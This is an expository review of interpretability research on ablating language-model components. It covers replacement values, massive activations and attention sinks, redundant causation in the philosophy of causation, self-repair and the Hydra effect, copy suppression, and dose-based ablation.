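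The choice of replacement value also matters when locating stored facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added noise to the vectors for a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", then restored parts of the network to see which brought back the right answer. Li and Janson repeated this in GPT-2 XL with noise and with an optimised constant, restoring five attention layers at a time at the last token. With noise, the best group of layers recovered 20.2 per cent of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0 per cent on average. With the constant, the figures were 42.6 and 1.7 per cent. The constant therefore shows a much sharper difference between layers, but this result isn't necessarily more accurate, and nobody knows where these facts are actually stored.

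Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation doesn't remove all spoofing. If every value of a component gives later layers definite information about the input, no constant is neutral. They also concede that the method may elicit mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task, especially when the network can reach the same answer in several ways. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But GPT-2 small has eight backup name mover heads for the task they tested. Optimal ablation measures how well the network could perform without a component's information, and the network may perform well without a component it normally uses.

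### Massive activations

The effect of the replacement value is especially clear for a few extreme values in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that many language models have a few activations thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, a short text produces about 40,000 activations at each layer, of which at most four are massive. They occur in two fixed coordinates of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and persist from layer 2 to layer 30. In one example the largest was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. They also vary little between texts. The largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

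The researchers changed the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the network run as usual. Setting them to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. When they set the massive activations to their means instead, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy changed by 0.01 percentage points.

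Together, the two results suggest that later layers depend on these four numbers being present but get almost no information about the text from them. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare the numbers to a bias term, the constant b in y = Wx + b. The first result alone could suggest that the numbers hold vital information about the text, and the second alone that they do nothing.

Neither ablation shows what the constant is for, so the researchers looked at attention. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. After the massive activations appear, most of the attention in LLaMA2-7B goes to the tokens that carry them, a pattern known as an *attention sink*. The heads copy nearly the same value from these tokens to every position, in effect adding a constant to the stream. The researchers then trained a version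 of GPT-2 with an explicit, learnable constant in each head. It performed as well as ordinary GPT-2 and never developed massive activations. This result is stronger evidence about the function of massive activations than either ablation, because it tests a specific account of what they do.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two ablations in many more models. The table gives the perplexity of six of these models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

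| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean is harmless in every model tested, but setting them to zero causes damage that ranges from slight to catastrophic. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would be badly damaged. A massive activation can therefore be nearly constant without the network depending on it, and only zero ablation shows whether it does.

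### What later work found about their role

Zeroing can do similar harm in two models for different reasons. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held the three most extreme coordinates at zero or at their layer's median throughout three models. Prediction loss rose by at least 4.5 in all three, compared with at most 0.18 for random coordinates. The share of attention on the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, but it barely changed in GPT-2 (0.547 to 0.550) and rose in Pythia-410m. Losing the attention sink could therefore explain the damage in Llama but not in the other two. The experiment used only eight text sequences.

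*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result: zeroing the weights that feed the three massive coordinates into the attention keys shrinks the sink. The two results may not conflict, because this intervention changes only the keys, whereas Li changed the stream itself and so affected every later component, including the normalisation steps that rescale the whole stream.

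Removing an attention sink does not settle its function. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) treats zero ablation of a sink as a test of whether the network needs it, not as the selective removal of particular information, because cutting off so much attention can disrupt other computations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), eliminating the sink hurt performance but moderately weakening it improved performance, so full deletion was misleading about the effect of a smaller change.

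Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, attribute the massive activations to the way transformers normalise the stream. Before each attention or MLP block, the network divides a token's vector by its length. A few huge values dominate that length, so the division shrinks the other values towards zero. Very different tokens then have nearly the same vector, which attention heads can use as a fixed reference point. The researchers tested whether networks need this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. With the usual normalisation, perplexity was 10.1 and the largest activation was 3,818. When they replaced normalisation with a function that acts on each value separately, perplexity was 10.0, the largest activation was 153, and attention sinks still formed. A trained network may collapse when its massive activations are removed, even though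 a network with a slightly different design never needs them.

The size of massive activations may also serve a purpose during training, which ablating a finished network and measuring its predictions could not reveal. Normalisation largely hides a vector's size from the next layer, but it also scales down the gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, and does so more for larger vectors. Many later tokens attend to the sink and send gradients back to it, so a large vector there limits the total gradient. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, ablated the large coordinates one at a time in a small model and found that the gradient depended on the overall size of the token's vector, with no special role for the largest coordinate. Chance also partly determines which coordinates become massive. Three copies of Pythia-410m that differed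 only in their random seed had none of their top three coordinates in common, so a function ascribed to a numbered coordinate applies only to one trained network.

### Selective neurons

Long before researchers studied massive activations, they looked for important components by asking what single neurons respond to. In image classifiers, they found neurons that respond to particular objects or concepts, and assumed these were the places to look for the network's mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts two findings that bear on this assumption. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task. But in 2020, Bau and colleagues found that manipulating some interpretable neurons did affect a network's behaviour.

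An intervention can show that a neuron matters without showing what it does. Gregory made the same point about radios: removing a resistor may make a radio howl, but that doesn't mean the resistor's function is to suppress howling. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating in advance which operation the component performs and predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

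They also describe a finding from the prefrontal cortex that may help explain why selectivity can be a poor guide. Researchers could still decode task details from a population's activity after excluding every neuron that was selective on its own. If a network spreads information in the same way, deleting one selective neuron removes little information that the others don't also carry, whatever value replaces it.

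## Redundant causes in the philosophy of causation

When several neurons carry the same information, deleting one may change nothing even though the network was using it. Philosophers of causation have studied the same problem since the 1970s, under the name of redundant causes.

In 1973 David Lewis proposed an account of causation built on a simple test. For two separate events that both happened, E depends on C if E would not have happened without C. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and ablating a component is one way to apply it to a network. Lewis thought that dependence was enough for causation but that causation did not require it, because an effect can fail to depend on its own cause. This happens in three kinds of case:

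- *Overdetermination.* Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes a dry forest in which an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. Either would have burned the forest down, so the fire depends on neither.
- *Early preemption.* Two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other holds back on seeing her pull the trigger. Without her shot he would have fired, so the death does not depend on what she did.
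- *Late preemption.* Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later.

Everyone agrees that the assassin who fired is the cause in one preemption case and Suzy is the cause in the other. The cause is less clear in overdetermination. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) allows that one might call each event a cause, neither, or only the two together, but rules out picking one over the other.

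### An output that needs only one of two components

Suppose a network's output is on if component A or component B is on. For the input under study, both are on. A second network has the same output rule, but B is a backup that switches on only when A is off.

| Run | "Or" network: A, B, output | Backup network: A, B, output |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| A removed | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
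| B removed | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Both removed | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A removed, B held at its intact value | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

In either network, removing one component at a time makes it appear that neither has an effect. Removing both shows that at least one of them matters, but the two networks still produce the same output. To tell the networks apart, a researcher has to look at B's activation in the intact run or prevent B from responding when A is removed. The last row uses the second method, which is the same operation as measuring A's direct effect.

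### Lewis's repairs

Lewis's first remedy was to say that C causes E if a chain of events leads from C to E and each event depends on the one before. This works for the assassins. The bullet in mid-air depends on the first assassin's shot, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already held back. It fails for the bottle, because the shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock in mid-air when Billy's rock is also on its way and would shatter the bottle anyway.

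Lewis's later theory replaced dependence with influence. C influences E if a range of slightly different versions of C would have led to differences in whether, when or how E happened. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, or thrown sooner, the bottle would have shattered differently, whereas small changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. The theory also covers a case in which nothing interrupts the backup cause. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" together, and the soldiers advance because of the major, since they obey the higher rank. A different order from the major would have changed what they did, but a different order from the sergeant would not.

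Lewis's influence theory counts too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) discusses Jonathan Bennett's example, in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influenced when the forest burned, but few people would say it caused the fire. Lewis answers that we may neglect negligible influences, but this doesn't help with the rain and leaves open which influences are negligible. The same problem arises in a language model, since nearly every component shifts the logits a little. Preemption also remains unsettled. *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation* (Jovanović, 2025) defends a counterexample of Ned Hall's in which there is no chain of stepwise influence for Lewis to appeal to.

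### Holding other components at their actual values

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took another approach in 2001. They describe a situation by variables and by equations that fix each variable's value from the others, which is also how a neural network works. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

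1. X had the values x, and the outcome happened.
2. There are other values for X that would have prevented the outcome, perhaps with some further variables W held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the "or" network, A and the output are both on, so A meets the first condition. Switching A off leaves the output on, whether B is free to vary or held at its actual value of 1. A alone therefore fails the second condition, and so does B. Switching both off turns the output off, but switching off only one does not, so the pair is the cause. Halpern calls each member *part* of a cause.

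In the backup network, B is off in the actual case. If we hold B at 0 and switch A off, the output turns off, so A is a cause by itself. B is neither a cause nor part of one, because with A on, the output stays on whatever B does. These verdicts match what most people would say about the arsonist's fire and the assassins.

A causal model needs an extra variable to handle late preemption. Suppose B is always on, but a gate lets its signal through only when A is off. A model with just A, B and the output is identical to the "or" network, and it makes A only part of a cause. If the model also includes the gate, which is closed while A is on, a researcher can hold the gate closed and remove A. The output then turns off, so A is a full cause. Halpern solves the bottle case similarly, by adding a variable for whether Billy's rock hits. He also shows that extra variables can turn each part of an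 overdetermining pair into a cause. He regards this as a virtue, because the choice of variables reflects which details of the mechanism matter to us. In a neural network, whether a head counts as a cause can therefore change when the analysis moves from whole heads to neurons or directions.

Whether an event counts as a cause also depends on what could have happened instead. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which Julie gives Bob a lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half a dose. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose alone is the cause of his death. If her only alternative was half a dose, Bob would have survived only if both women had given less, so the two doses together are the cause, even though Jane did the same thing in both versions. In an ablation, the replacement value plays the role of Julie's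 alternative, so the choice between replacing B with zero and replacing it with its mean can change whether A counts as a cause.

Holding variables fixed can also create impossible situations. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station, so the flip seems irrelevant to the train's arrival. But if we undo the flip while holding fixed that the train did not take the left-hand track, the train is on neither track and never arrives, which makes the flip a cause. Halpern would add a rule to exclude such abnormal combinations. Andreas and Guenther (2022) see a deeper fault: the same strategy that lets counterfactual accounts handle overdetermination and preemption makes them get switches wrong. Similarly, in a neural network, freezing an inactive route while ablating the component that selected the active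 one can produce an off-distribution state.

Finally, to rule out a single head in GPT-2 small as a cause, a researcher might have to consider holding any subset of the other 143 heads fixed, about 10^43 possibilities. Halpern proved that the problem is NP-complete even for a single candidate cause, so no known method is fast in every case. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, instead sample the subsets and average the results into a graded score. Sampling makes larger models manageable, but if only a few subsets reveal a dependence, finding it can take as long as an exhaustive search.

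### Mueller's argument

Mueller argues that interpretability research has adopted the but-for test along with its faults. Suppose two neurons each push a later neuron close to its maximum. Ablating either one barely changes the later neuron, so a search that tests one component at a time misses both. Networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so Mueller expects such searches to miss those kinds consistently.

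Since nobody can test every combination, Mueller suggests greedy searches over sets of components, and also switching a component on where it is normally off. If A and B are both off, switching on either turns the output on, so this second method finds both. However, the result is the same in the "or" network and the backup network. It shows that B can produce the output, but not whether B did so on the original input.

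Mueller's other point is that dependence is not transitive. In Hall's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder, and survival depended on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Lewis counts a chain of dependence as causation, so on his account the boulder caused the survival. He accepted this, and thought it sounded wrong only because boulders generally endanger hikers. Halpern's definition doesn't have this consequence, since without the boulder the hiker survives whether or not we hold the ducking fixed.

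If B depends on A and C depends on B, then C also depends on A, provided that B lies on every path from A to C and A can give B every value B can take. Mueller thinks single neurons and heads will rarely meet these conditions, because so many paths bypass them. A researcher who has found that A affects B and B affects the output should therefore still test whether A affects the output.

Researchers make the opposite omission when they keep only components that affect the output. Marks and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1 to 3. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their circuit contained a layer 3 feature for succession, the step from one item to the next, but nothing that explained how the network computed it. Mueller repeated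 the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the logit difference. The new search revealed a path from layer 0 features for particular numbers, through layer 1 features for sequences of numbers, to layer 2 features for increasing sequences. A second path began with commas and led to features for commas inside lists of numbers.

The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the sampled texts more than counting. Mueller labelled the features by hand, and the case covers one feature in a small model. It shows that the choice of target hid the earlier steps, but it is weaker evidence of non-transitivity, because those steps may have affected the logits too little to pass the circuit's threshold.

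### How far the argument applies to language models

Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers can often prune a network without much loss, but this is poor evidence of overdetermination, since some of the pruned parts may have been doing nothing. When several components promote the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so each has an effect of its own. If A and B each add 2 to a logit difference of 4, removing either one halves the logit difference but leaves the right answer in place, so only the answer is overdetermined. Mueller replies that researchers reintroduce the problem when they use a cut-off to decide which components belong to the circuit. Saturation also remains a problem for graded measures, as with the two neurons near a later neuron's maximum.

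Preemption looks like the better-documented case. Mueller's examples are the backup name movers in GPT-2 small and the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. According to Mueller, a simple ablation would reveal the preempting component and miss only the backup. This is true if the backup only partly compensates for the ablated component. But in the backup network above, B replaces A perfectly, so ablating A changes nothing and reveals neither component.

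Whether backup heads are preempted depends on how much they contribute in the intact run, whether the name movers' activity suppresses them, and whether they could produce the behaviour without the name movers. Wang and colleagues found that the backup heads normally make a small contribution. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis treats the distinction between joint causation and preemption as a matter of degree. A supposed backup that makes about as much difference as the main cause is a joint cause, but if the gap between them is large enough, the backup can be called preempted.

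The hypothetical network in the first section shows an intermediate case. Head A added 2 to the logit difference, while head B added 1 normally and 2 when A was ablated. B was already a joint cause, and the extra 1 that A had suppressed made up only half the loss. "Preemption" describes only that extra 1. The term fits even less well when a head that normally lowers the right answer's score lowers it less after an ablation, because such a head offsets the damage without being a second source of the answer. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring how later components compensate, provided that they record what each component did before the ablation as well as after it.

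### What caused this output, and what the mechanism is

Halpern distinguishes *actual causality*, which concerns particular events, from *type causality*, which concerns general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". The first asks what caused this output on this input. Someone who wants the mechanism is asking for the equations, which also cover inputs and interventions that have not occurred. (James Woodward's theory of causation, which specifies what counts as a proper intervention, is mainly about general claims.)

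A component can belong to the mechanism without causing the output being studied. In the backup network, B did not cause the output, but anyone who leaves B out of the mechanism will wrongly predict that the output goes off when A fails. Missing a fully preempted backup is therefore not an error about the causes of that output, but it leaves the account of the mechanism incomplete. Missing one of two overdetermining components is an error about both.

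A correct list of causes does not determine the mechanism. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition, which lets researchers test a cause while setting other variables to values they did not actually have, A and B are each causes whether the output needs only one of them or both. But removing A alone preserves the output only if the output needs just one of them.

Wang and colleagues' two circuits for the indirect object task can be read this way. The smaller one matched the full model better on ordinary sentences, but the larger one included the backup heads and so gave more information about what the model would do under further ablations. The comparison is confounded because the smaller circuit also left out the negative name movers, which are active on ordinary sentences.

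## Compensation after a component is removed

Wang and colleagues noticed that each kind of head in the indirect object circuit had several copies, so they ablated all three known name movers at once to check whether they had overlooked any. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated the path patching with the name movers still ablated, found other heads acting directly on the logits, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

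In the intact model, four of the eight spare heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the subject from its first position, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that head 6 of layer 10 (written 10.6) places 0.29 of its attention on the correct name in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. With the name movers removed, it adds 0.21.

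Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had taught the network to manage without some of its parts.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of its top answer. For each attention and MLP layer, they compared the direct effect on this logit with the total effect of a resample ablation, using activations from 15 other prompts.

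McGrath et al. (2023) expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect on the output, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they measured the direct effect of every later layer again after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

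Early layers have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because later layers build on their output. The last layers have mainly a direct effect, since few layers come after them. Compensation is strongest for the layers in between, where later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance and came almost entirely from the MLPs.

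Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, though it may still have contributed to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that the model seemed to use parameters to compensate for damage that never occurs in use. They conjectured that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor robustness, but they did not test this.

### Self-repair one head at a time

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

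self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is ablated. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by more than 0.5, the result is negative, which Rushing and Nanda attribute to breakage in later components.

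"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" resample-ablated every head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training text, and did similar tests on other models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, which was incomplete on average but varied widely between tokens. For one head in Pythia-410M, the repair was close to nothing on some tokens and exceeded the head's direct effect on others, so that the model predicted those tokens better without the head. Another head had substantial direct effects that were not clearly related to the effects of ablating it. Adding back a fixed percentage therefore cannot correct an ablation result.

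Rushing and Nanda think compensation does limited harm to circuit discovery. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation seldom pushes an important component's measured effect below the cut-off, although it can change whether a borderline component is included.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair. This model runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so no attention head or MLP comes after these heads. Only the final LayerNorm could have compensated for their removal.

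LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. If r is the stream and L is the direction that raises the correct token's logit, then, leaving aside a constant,

logit = (r · L) / S

An ablation in the last layer changes r by ΔH, the change in the head's output, and S to S′. The new logit is

logit′ = (r · L) / S′ + (ΔH · L) / S′

With the direct effect measured at the original scale, ΔDE = (ΔH · L) / S. Subtracting the old logit from the new one gives

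Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the stream gets shorter, S/S′ is above 1 and the first term amplifies the other components' contributions. For example, if the logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the removed head had a direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The self-repair is therefore 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19, even though no other component has changed its output.

Ablating a head with a large direct effect usually shortens the residual stream, because the head tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream and its replacement usually doesn't. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the stream got shorter on 91 per cent of tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head sometimes raised the correct logit, even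 though that head had been supporting it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate the share due to LayerNorm at around 30 per cent across models. They sometimes describe this as a share of the self-repair, but they calculate it as a share of the head's direct effect. The calculation covers only the top 2 per cent of tokens for each head and clips each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent, because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. An average of 30 per cent could arise if rescaling replaced the whole direct effect on three tokens in ten and did nothing on the others. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate. Holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation removes this source of repair.

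### Anti-erasure and copy suppression

Much of the remaining repair comes from components that normally cancel part of the ablated component's effect. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, for a net contribution of 0.3x. If ablating the early component also stops the later one from subtracting, the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the measured self-repair is 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*.

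Researchers have traced compensation to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. When they ablated one head in Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most on a given token usually did so by lowering the correct token's logit less than before. A few neurons can provide much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the single most important neuron made up for at least a tenth of an ablated head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The important neurons usually differed from one prompt to the next, however, and thousands of others changed slightly in ways that largely cancelled out.

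Attention heads can also compensate for a removed component. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that head 10.7, one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, suppresses predictions that merely copy an earlier word, which reduces the model's overall loss on text in general. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

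The evidence includes the head's weights as well as its behaviour. For 85 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9 per cent of its direct effect on the model's predictions.

On the indirect object task, the name movers copy "Mary" and head 10.7 suppresses it. Once the name movers are removed, head 10.7 has no copied prediction to suppress. The two negative name movers accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair among the later heads. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which had not strongly opposed the answer before the ablation but began to support it afterwards.

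### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that all of this apparent repair reflects a fixed dependence between components that is already at work in the intact network. An ordinary ablation cannot test this idea because it only compares the network with and without the component, so they varied the component's signal in steps.

Their main task was to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer. If a neuron takes the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a. The researchers set the neuron to

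a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

At a dose λ of 1, the neuron has its normal value. At 0, it has the midpoint value, which carries no information about which statement the model was given. At −1, it has its partner's value, as in activation patching. Any other replacement value v corresponds to the dose λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The standard ablations can differ widely on this scale. For the component that took the value 51 for singular subjects and 49 for plural ones, mean ablation on a singular sentence is a dose of 0, patching in the plural value is a dose of −1, and zero ablation is a dose of −50. Even mean ablation can give a dose far from 0. In the true-or-false task, its doses reached 5.1 in magnitude, because a small shift is a large dose when the contrast between two statements is small.

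In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounts for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. They held the core at a chosen dose, patched a later component r with the value it takes on the partner statement at the corresponding dose, and recorded how much of the model's preference for the right verdict this removed. The result, E, is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. They propose the law

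E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A component with a negative γ is called a *counterweight*, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive γ is called a *relay*.

For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, own is about −1.79 and γ is about −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.95 with the core intact and −1.79 with the core's signal removed. The neuron therefore opposes the right verdict strongly in the first state and less strongly in the second. An experimenter who compared only these two states would record the difference of 1.16 as repair, even though the neuron still opposes the right verdict.

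The researchers tested 81 neurons and other directions downstream of the cores. For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with an out-of-sample R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The dependence also tended to be stronger when the core's output weights better matched the later component's input weights, which suggests that it formed during training, before any intervention.

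They repeated the test on the indirect object circuit, with two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two others barely responded. The last, the second negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers held head 10.7 at its dosed value too.

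### What the slope leaves open

Three hypothetical components illustrate what these results can and cannot distinguish. Each comes after component A and produces exactly 1 unit of self-repair when A is ablated.

| Later component | Contribution with A intact | A's signal halved | A's signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded opponent | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Graded backup | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Backup with a threshold | 0 | 0 | +1 |

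The intermediate dose distinguishes the backup with a threshold from the other two. The new experiments are strongest here, because a component that switched on abruptly would have missed the fitted line at the half doses. The response is not exactly straight, though. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error on the held-out results, and most responses level off beyond a dose of −1. The count of 68 also needs careful interpretation, because it includes directions whose responses had a slope, without testing whether those responses were straight.

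The graded opponent and the graded backup have the same slope, −1, so telling them apart requires looking at what the component contributes in the intact network. Some of the counterweights, including the Qwen neuron, clearly oppose the right verdict there. But Ahmad and colleagues list 14 directions in Llama that came to support the verdict under at least one of their interventions, and eight of these had contributed almost nothing beforehand. In GPT-2 small, one of the seven "counterweights" is head 10.0, an ordinary name mover that supports the right answer in the intact model. Its negative slope means that it contributes more when the other name movers carry less signal. "Release of opposition" is a loose description of this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call such dependence an interaction effect, which doesn't imply that one component opposes another.

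The single explanation fits head 10.6 less well. The head's contribution tripled in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, yet it is one of the two heads that barely responded to the dose. This may be because one experiment removed the name movers, while the other exchanged the signals of only two of them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that stay unconnected to the core until an ablation activates them.

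Rushing and Nanda suggest how backup heads could work without responding to damage. Perhaps each layer corrects the errors that remain in the answer carried by the residual stream. The first head able to move a name does so, which leaves later heads nothing to correct. If the first head is ablated, the name has not yet been moved when the stream reaches the later heads, so they move it. In support, Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated, and also when given the name movers' usual input. The account does not cover every head, since other heads do not seem to compensate for ablated induction heads or previous token heads.

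How far the dose law extends is also uncertain. The main experiments used one task and measured the answer at one token. The researchers chose directions whose output weights make words such as "true", "false" and "wrong" more or less likely. This avoided the earlier practice of selecting components that had changed after an ablation, but it favours components that write directly for or against the verdict. The ratio of counterweights to relays is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network. The test on GPT-2 small used heads that other researchers had selected, but only ten of them, and some conclusions changed when the intact run was left out of the fit.

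### Two estimates of rescaling

Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the changes they checked, and at most 0.6 per cent for doses down to −1. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 per cent may be higher because the interventions differ. Deleting a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream vector. Swapping a neuron's value for its partner's substitutes a value of similar size, and at stronger doses the replacement is larger than the original, so the vector can grow. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling occurs under deletion and has to be controlled for there.

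The two percentages also measure different things. Rushing and Nanda divide the boost to the entire logit, most of which comes from components they did not ablate, by the ablated head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues measure how much rescaling changed the contribution of one later neuron. A factor of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but changes a neuron's contribution of −1.4 by only about 0.03. Rescaling can therefore matter for the output while explaining almost nothing about a particular neuron.

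### Repair or release

The word "repair" suggests that the network has spare capacity that takes over when a component is removed. If the ablation only makes another component suppress the same output less, no spare capacity is involved, and there is much less need to explain why a network would use parameters for backups. Copy suppression is useful on ordinary text because it makes the model less overconfident, and its effect under ablation is a by-product.

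The distinction also affects how to interpret the size of an ablation effect. In the first section's hypothetical network, head A contributed 2 to the output, but ablating it lowered the output by only 1 because head B made up the rest. The ablation therefore understated A's contribution to the original output. If B had instead subtracted 1 in response to A, it would already have cancelled half of A's contribution in the intact network, and the drop of 1 would correctly measure A's net contribution.

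Real networks seem to contain both components that compensate for a removed component and components that oppose it. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name on the indirect object task. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, changes in all other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and normalisation for the remainder. The 0.51 may include some reduced opposition, because it covers erasing neurons in the MLPs.

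They also compared models of different sizes at the point where the ablated heads had been contributing 0.5 logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Restored by the rest of the network | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |

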